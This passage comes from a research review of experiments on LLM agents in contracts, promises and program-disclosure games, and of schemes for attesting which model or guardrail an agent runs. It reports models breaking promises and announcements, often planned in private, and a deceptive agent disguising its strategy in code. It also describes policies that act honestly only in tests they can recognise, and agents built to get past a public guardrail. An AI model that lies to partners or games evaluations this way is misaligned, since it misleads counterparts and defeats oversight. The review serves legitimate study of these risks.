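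While the items stayed in the room, students in the two groups handed over about the same amount. Another experimenter then claimed that leaving them had been a mistake and restarted the game without them. Students whose partner had volunteered now handed over more than before, and those whose partner had followed instructions handed over less. Students had also rated volunteers as more trustworthy than partners who followed instructions, at 5.32 compared with 4.20 on a nine-point scale. The result for money came from only 43 students and just reached statistical significance, so it needs replicating, but the pattern fits Yamagishi's distinction between assurance and trust. Whether the partner had volunteered made little difference to the amounts while the wallet and phone gave students assurance, but it affected them after the items were removed.

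These findings seem to conflict with Malhotra and Murnighan's $8 game, in which trust fell after a binding contract ended, even though the partner had originally chosen the contract. The most likely explanation is that participants in that game had just learned that their partner had turned the contract down. In the hostage experiments, the committee disbanded after finding nothing wrong, or an experimenter apologised for a mistake, so nobody had reason to suspect the party that had posted the hostage.

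All three experiments measured observers' beliefs, and none can show whether those beliefs were correct. The companies' responses were fictional, and the same experimenter played both the trustworthy volunteer and the less trustworthy partner who followed instructions. No sender, honest or dishonest, chose whether to post anything, so the experiments provide no evidence about which types would volunteer. The students responded as though volunteering distinguishes honest senders from dishonest ones. That would be reasonable if many people were willing to trust an unbound partner, but mistaken in the free-bond example, where a selfish agent volunteers as readily as a cooperative one. A company that has just suffered a scandal may be closer to the free-bond example, because few customers will trust it without some security.

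Observers may also find it hard to tell whether an AI agent is offering a bond voluntarily. The agent could be making its own choice, following its operator's instructions or complying with a marketplace rule that its partner hasn't read.

If observers keep trusting volunteers after the bond ends, selfish agents have a further reason to volunteer. Suppose a hospital never trusts strangers without a bond, but stops requiring one after a single deal in which the agent volunteered a bond and behaved honestly. Over two deals, a selfish agent can collect 3 in the first and 5 in the second by cheating once it is unbonded, for a total of 8, while a cooperative agent gets 6. Each would have got 2 without volunteering, so volunteering gains the selfish agent 6 and the cooperative agent only 4.

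## Whether agents that accept binding agreements also cooperate without them

A selfish agent has good reason to accept a binding agreement when its partners would otherwise refuse to deal with it, so many agents that accept such agreements might cheat without them. Researchers can check this by having the same language models play the same games with and without binding agreements.

Tewolde et al. and Wyse et al. both ran experiments of this kind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang et al. (2026) offered no contracts but recorded how often models did what they had just said they would do. All the models tested were released before July 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

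### Contracts in one-off games

Tewolde and colleagues used four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of the trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the public goods game, each player keeps its money or puts it in a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose a price between 2 and 5. The cheaper seller gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2.

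The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini played both with and without step-by-step reasoning, so Tewolde and colleagues count six models. Every combination of the six played each game three times. The prompts labeled the actions A0 and A1 and left out the games' names, which made it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer.

When contracts were available, each agent began by designing one. A contract assigns a number to each action. A player who takes that action receives that many points from the others, or gives them that many if the number is negative. The agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most approvals won. Finally, each agent decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

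Suppose the winning contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma attaches 2 to cooperating and 0 to defecting. A player's payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

A player that cares only about its own points defects without this contract and cooperates under it. It also signs the contract, because it can expect 2 points with it and 1 without.

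In another version of the experiment, agents proposed and voted on mediators. A mediator is a simple program that plays for anyone who delegates to it. Everyone knows its full plan in advance, so it resembles an escrowed policy. Agents could still play for themselves instead of delegating. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does.

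Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population of users who gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | Average payoff after users switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
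| Changing partners, with records of past play | 0.23 to 0.32 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The most important limit on these results is that the prompts told every model to maximise its own total points. The results therefore show how models act under selfish instructions rather than how they are disposed to act. A model that would otherwise cooperate might defect here because it was following its instructions. Tewolde and colleagues chose the instruction deliberately, since the games are dilemmas only if points capture everything the players care about.

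Within that limit, signing revealed almost nothing about how a model would play without a contract, because signing was common even among models that rarely cooperated without one. Without contracts or any other mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Yet in three of the four games, at least one proposed contract won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all the agents signed the winning contract even more often.

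GPT-4o is the exception. Without any mechanism, it cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. If accepting contracts and cooperating without them went together, GPT-4o should have done well once contracts were available, but it had the lowest score of the six, 0.45. The score doesn't show whether it refused to sign contracts or signed them and then played badly.

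GPT-4o's explanations also suggest that goodwill played little part in its cooperation without binding agreements. In some cases it worked out that one action was always better for it but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This fits Tilli's warning that some models may cooperate only because they are poor at strategy. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching models, GPT-4o disappeared from the population without contracts, and average payoffs there fell even further.

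Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. It defected without contracts, but Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" with them, so its generosity under contracts did not mean that it would cooperate without them. In the public goods game with contracts, it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 in the same game, partly because contracts can move points from one player to another. The margin of error on Claude's average is wide (plus or minus 0.62), so the size of its loss is uncertain.

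Claude was also the best at drafting contracts for the trust game. Its proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. Drafting skill is part of an agent's commitment capacity, but Claude still defected when there was no contract.

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Under any of the mechanisms, the models' most common reasons for cooperating were that it would maximise their own payoff and that it was the equilibrium strategy. In the public goods game, self-interest appeared in about 90% of the explanations. Aversion to inequality and conformity to social norms almost never appeared. Without a mechanism, trust or the common good appeared as a reason in only a few responses, all from Gemini. A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its choice, but here it matches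 both the choices and the instructions.

The simulated switching suggests that a marketplace where every deal comes with a contract could reach full cooperation even if almost every agent in it would defect without one.

### Contracts and promises in the same game

In Tewolde and colleagues' study, agents had either a contract or no agreement at all. Wyse and colleagues built a game, CT-Bench, in which agents can also make promises that nobody enforces, so an observer can compare how a model treats binding and non-binding agreements.

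Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a square, a player gives up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

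On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, then decide whether to keep those promises when payment is due. Before play starts, they can also spend up to eight turns negotiating a binding contract. This can be a tile contract, which a program enforces square by square; a plain-language contract, which a judge model interprets at each move; or a points contract, which commits a player to give the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal.

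The prompt matters here too, because each model was told that it was a selfish agent that cared only about its own score and that it should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. In the main experiment, each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each model broke its promises when there were no contracts, and how often its games produced an agreed contract when contracts were available.

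| Model | Promises broken | Points contracts accepted | Tile contracts accepted | Plain-language contracts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 80% | 54% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 100% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 91% | 86% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 99% | 82% | 96% |

Models accepted contracts 86% of the time on average. Accepting them does not appear to be a sign of a cooperative disposition, since Haiku, which broke the fewest promises, also accepted the fewest contracts. Wyse and colleagues report its average acceptance rate as 67%, though its three rates in the table average 64%. Qwen3-30B broke nearly every promise it made but accepted nearly all points and plain-language contracts.

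The pattern depends almost entirely on Haiku, so it does not justify concluding that agents reluctant to sign are more cooperative. The other five models each accepted between 86% and 92% of contracts on average, but they broke between 13% and 94% of their promises. Haiku may have been more literal than the others in following the instruction to sign only if it strictly benefited. The models also played each board only once per contract type, except for GPT-4.1, which played each board five times.

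The figures for broken promises are also an imperfect measure of how cooperative a player is. A player could fail to pay because it had run out of chips, though this was probably uncommon, since the shortest route takes only six moves. A selfish player may also keep a promise because it still needs something from its partner. In one example, a model reasoned that paying for its partner's move would mean giving up a chip but would ensure that its partner paid in return.

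Keeping a promise is a harder test of cooperation when a player no longer needs its partner. On some boards, both squares next to the goal are the same colour, so one player controls the other's last step before the goal. Once that player has secured its own route, it loses a chip by keeping its promise and gets nothing back. Across all models, players in this position broke 30% of their promises without a contract and 21% with points contracts, which can give them a share of their partner's finishing points.

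Still, all six models had the same selfish instructions, and the share of promises they broke ranged from 1% to 94%, so the instructions alone can't explain the results. The models must also have differed in how they interpreted the instructions, how well they planned, or how much weight they gave to keeping their word. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and only the last has much to do with a cooperative disposition.

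### What models did outside the contract

Contracts in CT-Bench often didn't cover all the payments that the players needed, so players still made promises after signing. This allows a more direct test of whether an agent that has bound itself to some payments is more likely to keep its promises about the rest.

On the whole, having contracts available barely changed how often the models broke their other promises. They broke 32% of their promises on average without contracts, and 29% to 33% of the promises they made alongside contracts. Qwen3-30B broke 94% of its promises without contracts and between 86% and 94% with them, even though it had accepted a contract in most of those games. Haiku broke between 0% and 7%. GPT-4.1 was the main exception. It broke 23% of its promises without contracts, 14% alongside points contracts, 17% alongside tile contracts and none alongside plain-language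 ones.

Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models, on boards where each player needed the other. Haiku kept all 81 promises it made to GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 kept 81 of the 109 it made to Haiku. GPT-4.1 finished between 7.5 and 9 points ahead, depending on which model went first. With tile contracts, their scores were almost equal. But their combined score was higher without a contract, so binding contracts did little to help a pair that mostly kept their promises anyway.

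The games between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-30B went very differently. Qwen kept 6 of its 133 promises.

| Who went first | GPT-4.1, no contract | Qwen3-30B, no contract | GPT-4.1, tile contract | Qwen3-30B, tile contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 54.0 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.2 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 65.2 |

When Qwen went first without a contract, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, reached the goal and then stopped cooperating. When it went second, it rejected offers that would have helped both players, and both did badly. A tile contract made Qwen a partner that GPT-4.1 could work with. Qwen's behavior in the games with contracts gave no reason to expect how it behaved without them.

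Contracts could even reduce unenforced cooperation. On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a tile contract, but only 46% with a plain-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game of the four the players needed between them, so the players had to arrange the rest by promising to pay for each other's moves. They proposed 1.4 such deals per game with plain-language contracts, compared with 3.0 with tile contracts. When a model with a plain-language contract declined to trade, it cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time. The models seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as complete. This is a failure of planning more than of goodwill, but it still left partners short of the goal.

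### Binding agreements that favour one side

An agent that readily signs contracts may be signing very unequal ones. Wyse and colleagues found this mostly with points contracts on the boards where Blue needed Red and Red didn't need Blue. In 39% of these contracts, and 74% of those between the two Qwen models, only one player stood to receive anything from the other. Tile contracts were more balanced, and on the same boards 49% of them had both players paying for the same number of squares.

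One negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 shows how this happened. Blue needed a single red chip. Red opened by asking for 20 points if Blue reached the goal and offered nothing in return. Blue offered 5. Red came down to 18, and after more bargaining they settled on 18 for Red and none for Blue.

The deal is better for Blue than it looks. If both players can take six-move routes, Red would score 70 points without the deal and Blue would score none. With the deal, Red gives up a chip worth 5 points and receives 18 points, ending with 83. Red's chip covers one of Blue's moves, which saves Blue a chip, so Blue reaches the goal with 75 points and keeps 57 after giving Red its 18. The contract doesn't force Red to hand over the chip, but Red gains 13 points by doing so. Like the lopsided deal between the two hospitals, this is a hard bargain in which both sides gain.

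Points contracts made little difference to whether the players helped each other. Both players reached the goal in 62% of games with these contracts and 60% of games without any contract. Many agents agreed to terms that gave them a reason to cooperate but then failed to act on it.

Wyse and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to identify the tactics in each negotiation. When Red was the stronger player and presented an offer as final, it gained on average 7.4 points more than it gave up. Invoking a deadline was associated with a gain of 1.3 points on boards where the players needed each other, but usually with a loss where one player was stronger. The tactics may not have caused these results, since a player might issue an ultimatum only when it can see that the other is ready to give in. A separate comparison supports the idea that bargaining strength matters. When GPT-4.1 could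 see its partner's chips and best route, the stronger player gained a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it couldn't.

Keeping promises and bargaining gently did not always go together. Haiku appealed to fairness in 74% of its contract negotiations, compared with 39% for the other models. But on a board where both players could reach the goal alone, one Haiku agent warned its partner, "If you don't accept this, I proceed independently and you score 0 points." The warning was false, either because Haiku was bluffing or because it had misread the board. The two Llama models were the least likely to argue that the other side depended on them more, doing so in 17.5% of cases compared with 54% for the rest, but one of them, Llama 4 Scout, broke more than half of its promises.

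### Announcements that nobody enforces

Shi and colleagues studied agents that announced their next action but were free to take a different one. Such an announcement is weaker than a promise made in exchange for a favour.

Groups of five agents, each prompted to maximise its own outcome, played ten rounds of each of six games. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would tell the others. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their real actions in private. After seeing the results, they rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and carried those ratings into the next round.

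How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. These are the lowest and highest rates in groups of five copies of the same model:

| Model | Lowest share of announcements broken | Highest share of announcements broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

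Claude's perfect record in the weakest-link game is little evidence of its character, because an agent that expects the others to do as they announced gains nothing by cheating. Everyone's reward in that game depends on the lowest effort that anyone makes. If the other four agents make an effort of 5, the fifth gets 5 by matching them and 4 by dropping to an effort of 4. Claude broke most of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, where someone has to give up a point to save everyone in the group from losing 5, and each agent would like somebody else to do it.

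Llama 4 Maverick appears in both this study and CT-Bench. It broke 13% of its promises on the coloured board but 98.6% of its announcements in the El Farol game. A single test of how a model behaves without binding agreements, like a single signed contract, is a poor guide to how it will act elsewhere.

Breaking an announcement isn't always uncooperative, either. In the diner's dilemma, five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives its diner $5 of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. But if one diner orders the expensive dish while the other four order the cheap one, that diner comes out $6.80 ahead and the others come out $1.80 ahead each.

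GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke nearly all their announcements in this game. The GPT agents said they would order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, so each ended up with $2. The Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and averaged $2.99. If their announcements had been binding, the Llama agents would have gained almost a third less, unless they had changed what they announced.

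Agents can also be honest in their announcements and still play selfishly. In the public goods game, five agents each had 5 tokens and chose how many to put in a pot, which grew by half before they split it equally. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both broke almost every announcement in the first round and very few by the last. In a group of GPT agents, the average payoff in the last round was 5.03, barely above the 5 that each would get if nobody contributed, because the agents were announcing that they would give almost nothing and then doing so. In a group of Claude agents, the average payoff had risen to 6.07, which means they contributed about 2 of their 5 tokens each on average.

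Groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents showed the same thing in the diner's dilemma. In the first round, both Claude and GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although everyone kept ordering the expensive dish and nobody was better off. The ratings measured whether announcements predicted actions, which is roughly what a record of kept contracts would also measure.

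Shi and colleagues found that when agents broke an announcement, they had usually planned to in private. In the groups that broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were planned. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaks. It may have changed its decision after hearing from the other agents, which is less troubling than planning to mislead them. A private plan is only text that the model produced when asked for one, and Shi and colleagues caution that it may not reflect what drove the decision.

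Models also differed in how much they relied on what others announced, and relying on it could lose them money. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the diner's dilemma and announced first, it averaged $0.02 a round while each Claude agent averaged $2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents said they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. Announcing last, after hearing all four, slightly lowered Llama's earnings. Ten rounds of seeing what the others really ordered didn't close the gap.

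## What disclosed code or an escrowed policy reveals about the agent behind it

The same language model can keep most of its promises in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so a new partner may learn little from an agent's past conduct. The partner could instead examine whatever will choose the agent's actions. For the hospital agent, this might be a short program for a single swap or a fixed policy for every swap. The partner could also ask which language model the agent runs on, identified by its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Or it could ask to inspect the whole deployed system, including the model's instructions, its tools and the operator's other software.

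| What the agent discloses | What a counterpart can verify | What it must still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short program for one interaction | What the program does, by reading it, testing it or proving things about it | That this program will make the choice, that its inputs are true, and what the next program will do |
| A fixed policy | That the rule hasn't changed | How the rule behaves in situations nobody has tested |
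| A model's weights | Which model produces the outputs | The instructions, tools and data that the model receives |
| The whole deployed system | That each listed component matches an approved version | That the list is complete, that the approved version behaves well, and that the operator won't change it later |

### Whether a model can read another agent's program

A short program is the easiest of these to examine, if the counterpart can understand code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. Their test, SPARC, uses 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the public Axelrod software library. A language model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to check the predictions.

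A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so there was also a version of the code without comments or informative class names, and another in which software had scrambled almost every name.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | Names scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
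| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models were clearly following the logic of the code, not just the names. They still misjudged about one program in eight, and all the models did worse on programs that make some choices at random. Newer models would probably score higher. But these programs mostly respond to a partner's past moves, so whoever wrote them had little reason to mislead readers of the code, while an agent that discloses a program to win a deal may have one.

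SPARC also uses a narrow definition of cooperation. The Axelrod library's *Strategy index* describes a program by Morton Davis that cooperates for ten rounds and then defects if its partner has ever defected. Under SPARC's definition, this program is cooperative. But if it plays 20 rounds, with the hospitals' payoffs, against a partner whose only defection is a mistake in round three, it defects in each of the last ten rounds and finishes with 77 points to its partner's 32. Without the mistake, each would have scored 60. A program that can read its partner's code could pass the same test and still exploit any partner whose code forgives a first defection.

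### Programs by cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. Two agents played ten matches, and each wrote a new program for every match. Before writing, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match. While running, each program could also read the opponent's current code.

Some pairs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in each match. Others played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for each coin it collects, whatever the colour, and loses two points when its opponent takes a coin of the player's own colour. A cooperative player therefore takes only coins of its own colour.

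Selfish agents were told to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were told to do so as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents were told to maximise their score and consider misleading the opponent, including through how they presented their code.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Deceptive agents tried most often to exploit a weakness in the opponent's last program, and only they often used feints, which were programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, sometimes copied parts of it, and rarely tried to exploit it. Selfish agents mixed defence with exploitation.

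Deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents in either game, and selfish agents did best in the Coin Game. Agents of every kind generally scored highest against cooperative opponents, but cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to selfish and deceptive ones.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful kinds of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. So letting agents read each other's code didn't ensure that cooperative agents won out, at least with the one model that wrote all these programs.

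In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent's code revealed its strategy but not its plan to disguise that strategy. The agent privately planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to reuse parts of the opponent's code so that its program would look "harmless and familiar", add a decoy function, and describe the method in a comment as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comment. A careful reader could see that it predicted the opponent's reply and gave twice as much weight to taking an opponent's coin as to taking its own.

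The code showed how the program would play, but the intention to deceive appeared only in the plan. GPT-4o was given the agents' plans when it classified their programs, but the opponents didn't see them. The results therefore don't show how often an opponent could have recognised a deceptive agent from its code alone.

In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. The programs in a pair had no chance to coordinate beforehand, yet they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation. The instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on rules such as copying the partner's last move, so comparing code may have contributed little to the result. It is therefore unclear whether checking for similar code avoids the fragility of exact text matching.

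### An honest program that the operator can replace

Each program in these experiments governed one match, and its author could then write a different one. The same problem can arise in ordinary business.

Suppose a hospital buys 100 boxes of masks a day for ten days. The supplier's agent discloses its negotiating program, and attestation shows that this program is running. Each day the program looks up the cost of a box in the supplier's records, reports that cost to the hospital and offers the box at 10% more. A box costs the supplier $50, so the price is $55 and the supplier makes $500 a day. The hospital can rely on the program to report the recorded cost today.

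The supplier has kept the right to change the program overnight. It could install one that claims a cost of $60 and asks for $66, which would bring in $1,600 a day.

| What the supplier does | Hospital inspects once | Hospital inspects every day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the honest program | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Replaces it after the first day | $14,900 | $500 |

The last figure assumes that the hospital stops buying when it finds the dishonest program. A selfish supplier that expects only one inspection will disclose the honest program today and replace it tomorrow. If it expects daily inspections, it will keep the honest program for all ten days. In both cases it first discloses the same program an honest supplier would, so the hospital learns nothing from that disclosure about which kind of supplier it has.

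Giving up the right to replace the program could reveal more about the supplier. A selfish supplier that expected a single inspection would lose the chance of an extra $9,900, while an honest one would lose only flexibility. But as with a bond, this would distinguish the two only if the hospital was willing to buy without the extra commitment. Keeping the right doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest supplier may need to fix a bug.

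Even if the program is permanent, others still have to trust the supplier's records. If the supplier enters a false cost of $60, the program will use that figure and quote a price of $66.

### When the counterpart can't read the rule

Placing the policy in escrow would prevent the overnight replacement, but the policy may be too complicated to read. The counterpart then has to test it, and its tests cover only some of the situations that could arise.

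Duclaux and colleagues prove that this gap can remove the benefit of reading programs. Suppose each hospital could always replace its program with one that acts differently but that the other hospital couldn't distinguish from the original. Neither could then make its own honesty depend on whether the other's program was honest. The stable outcomes in which each hospital chooses one program would be exactly those of the original game, so both would cheat and save 1. Reading each other's programs therefore supports cooperation only to the extent that it reveals what those programs do.

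An escrowed policy can be fixed, thoroughly tested and still exploitative. If a partner tries the policy on 50 imaginary exchanges, it could be honest in all 50 and cheat in any exchange that it can tell apart from them. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter such cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from real dealings, and they connect the problem to AI models that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

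### Which model is answering

Many agents use a language model on another company's servers, requesting it by name and getting text back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that nothing in this exchange proves that the named model produced the text. The company could save money by using a smaller or older one. Gao and colleagues, whom the paper cites, tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 didn't match those of the developer's published weights.

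According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), checks that rely only on a model's output text fail against a determined provider. The provider can substitute another model at random for some requests, which makes statistical differences harder to detect, or recognise the test questions and send only those to the advertised model. According to the paper, the strongest option is attestation by protected hardware, which isolates the model from the rest of the machine. Outsiders also need a trustworthy fingerprint of the advertised model's weights to compare with the hardware's signed record.

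*AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes proof that a particular piece of code is running in a secure environment from proof that a particular model produced a particular output. A counterpart might need both, since an unmodified agent program could still send its questions to the wrong model.

Knowing which model an agent runs on isn't enough to predict how it will act. The cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents that wrote programs for each other all ran on the same model, Kimi-K2, and differed only in their instructions. A counterpart that had verified the weights still would not have known which kind of agent it faced.

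### Verifying the rest of the system

Some designs therefore cover more than the model. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that produces a signed record of the agent's code, the model, any add-ons that adjust the model, the software that coordinates them, the policy and the user's inputs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, the tools and a fingerprint of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) against approved versions, and blocks the agent if anything differs. So far ATI exists only as a simulation. It doesn't check the machine the agent runs on, and it checks the rest only once, when a request first enters the network.

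A counterpart can match a prompt's fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered the prompt, but can't learn from the match what the prompt says. The check would still succeed if the approved prompt instructed the agent to take whatever it can from strangers.

An operator that wants to keep its prompt secret can still prove the narrower claim that a response came from a program with a particular guardrail. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the agent stays private but runs inside a public program that applies the guardrail, a filter that checks the agent's responses. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this program and signs it together with a fingerprint of the response. A user can compute the expected fingerprints and compare them. When Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail, the signed record or the response, the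 comparison detected the change every time.

They warn against treating this as proof of safety. One of the guardrails caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. The user must still trust any outside model the agent calls and the cloud company whose hardware signs the record.

Weaker forms of attestation reveal even less. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider signs a record linking each request to its response, and says the scheme can't prove which weights the provider used or rule out hidden prompts. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer made the claim.

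Even with a complete and honest record of the deployed system, the counterpart would still have to vary the incentives and see how the system behaves, as Voudouris and colleagues describe. The record would help by showing that the counterpart is testing the same system it will deal with later. If the operator then changed the prompt, the old results might no longer apply.

### Why an honest agent might refuse to disclose

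Economists have an argument for treating a refusal to disclose as a bad sign. If agents can prove how trustworthy they are without giving anything up, the most trustworthy will do so to stand out. Observers will then think less of those that stay silent, which gives the next most trustworthy a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst are silent.

This argument fails if disclosure is costly or if observers don't know whether an agent can disclose. It can also fail if the information is dangerous to reveal. Suppose the hospital's program for buying masks contains the highest price the hospital will pay, $70. A supplier that reads the program can ask for $70 instead of $55, which would cost the hospital an extra $1,500 a day. The hospital therefore has good reason to hide the program even if nothing in it is deceptive.

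Suppose half of all agents are honest and the other half are exploiters. If 60% of honest agents and 80% of exploiters refuse to show their code, a refusal lowers the chance that an agent is honest only from 50% to about 43%.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which the party with the most to gain from being believed refuses to disclose information. Two countries are close to war over some territory. The first offers to divide it but doesn't know how strong the second country's army is. If the second country is strong, it would like to prove this and get a better offer. But inspectors assessing its army would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country would attack the weak point if it knew which place that was, but it won't attack on a guess, because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. So the strong country refuses inspection.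 If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it makes a poor offer and they go to war.

Someone selling information has a similar problem. A buyer wants to see the information before paying, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Schlegel and Sun (2025) suggest in *Conditional Recall* that AI agents could solve this by committing to forget. The buyer's agent would examine the information inside protected hardware, which would delete it if the two sides didn't agree on a sale. The seller would have to trust the hardware, which researchers have successfully attacked before, and be sure that the agent had kept no hidden copy.

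### Disclosing only to those who can't misuse it

DiGiovanni and Clifton's own remedy is to make disclosure conditional on what the other side has committed to do. It has four steps:

1. Each player learns its own private information and submits a program to act for it.
2. Each program examines the other to see whether it would disclose its own information and carry out its part of an agreed plan.
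3. If both would, they exchange the information and carry out the plan.
4. If one wouldn't, the other keeps its information secret from it and acts so as to limit what it can gain.

In the example, the agreed plan would divide the territory according to the countries' true strength and forbid an attack on the weak point. The first country would learn the weak point's location only if its program was already bound not to attack it. The strong country could then prove its strength safely, and the two could avoid the war.

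DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the commitment folk theorem to players with private information. They prove that conditional disclosure can support any feasible and individually rational outcome, including Pareto-optimal ones. They assume that the players are self-interested, so an agent's willingness to disclose on these terms wouldn't show that it was cooperative.

As in Oesterheld's program, a small probability, here called ε, of disclosing or cooperating without the full check stops the two programs from examining each other forever. It also makes them slightly exploitable. If the highest payoff in the game is u, a player can gain at most

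u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

by using a different program. With a highest payoff of 5 and ε at 1%, that is about 0.10. The design also prevents a program from knowing whether it is acting for real or another program is only simulating it, because a program that knew could cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real exchange.

The code an agent shares may also contain the secrets it wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping them in a separate module. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a sealed environment. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

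Each side would still have to show that the code it shared governs what it does. Agents from different developers might also be unable to interpret each other's commitments, especially if the commitments are implicit in a neural network's weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system had the transparency their scheme requires. If such transparency became easy to achieve and widely available, honest agents would have fewer reasons to keep their code secret, and refusing to share it would be stronger evidence against an agent than it is now.

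## Whether agents use binding for promises or for threats, and how to test it

A counterpart that has read an agent's code, or verified which model it runs on, may still not know how the agent would use the power to bind itself. The direct test would be to offer agents a choice between a binding promise and a binding threat. No published study appears to have given language models a device that binds them to carry out a threat. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which agents could threaten, and sometimes punish, each other but remained free to back down.

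### Agents with orders to coerce

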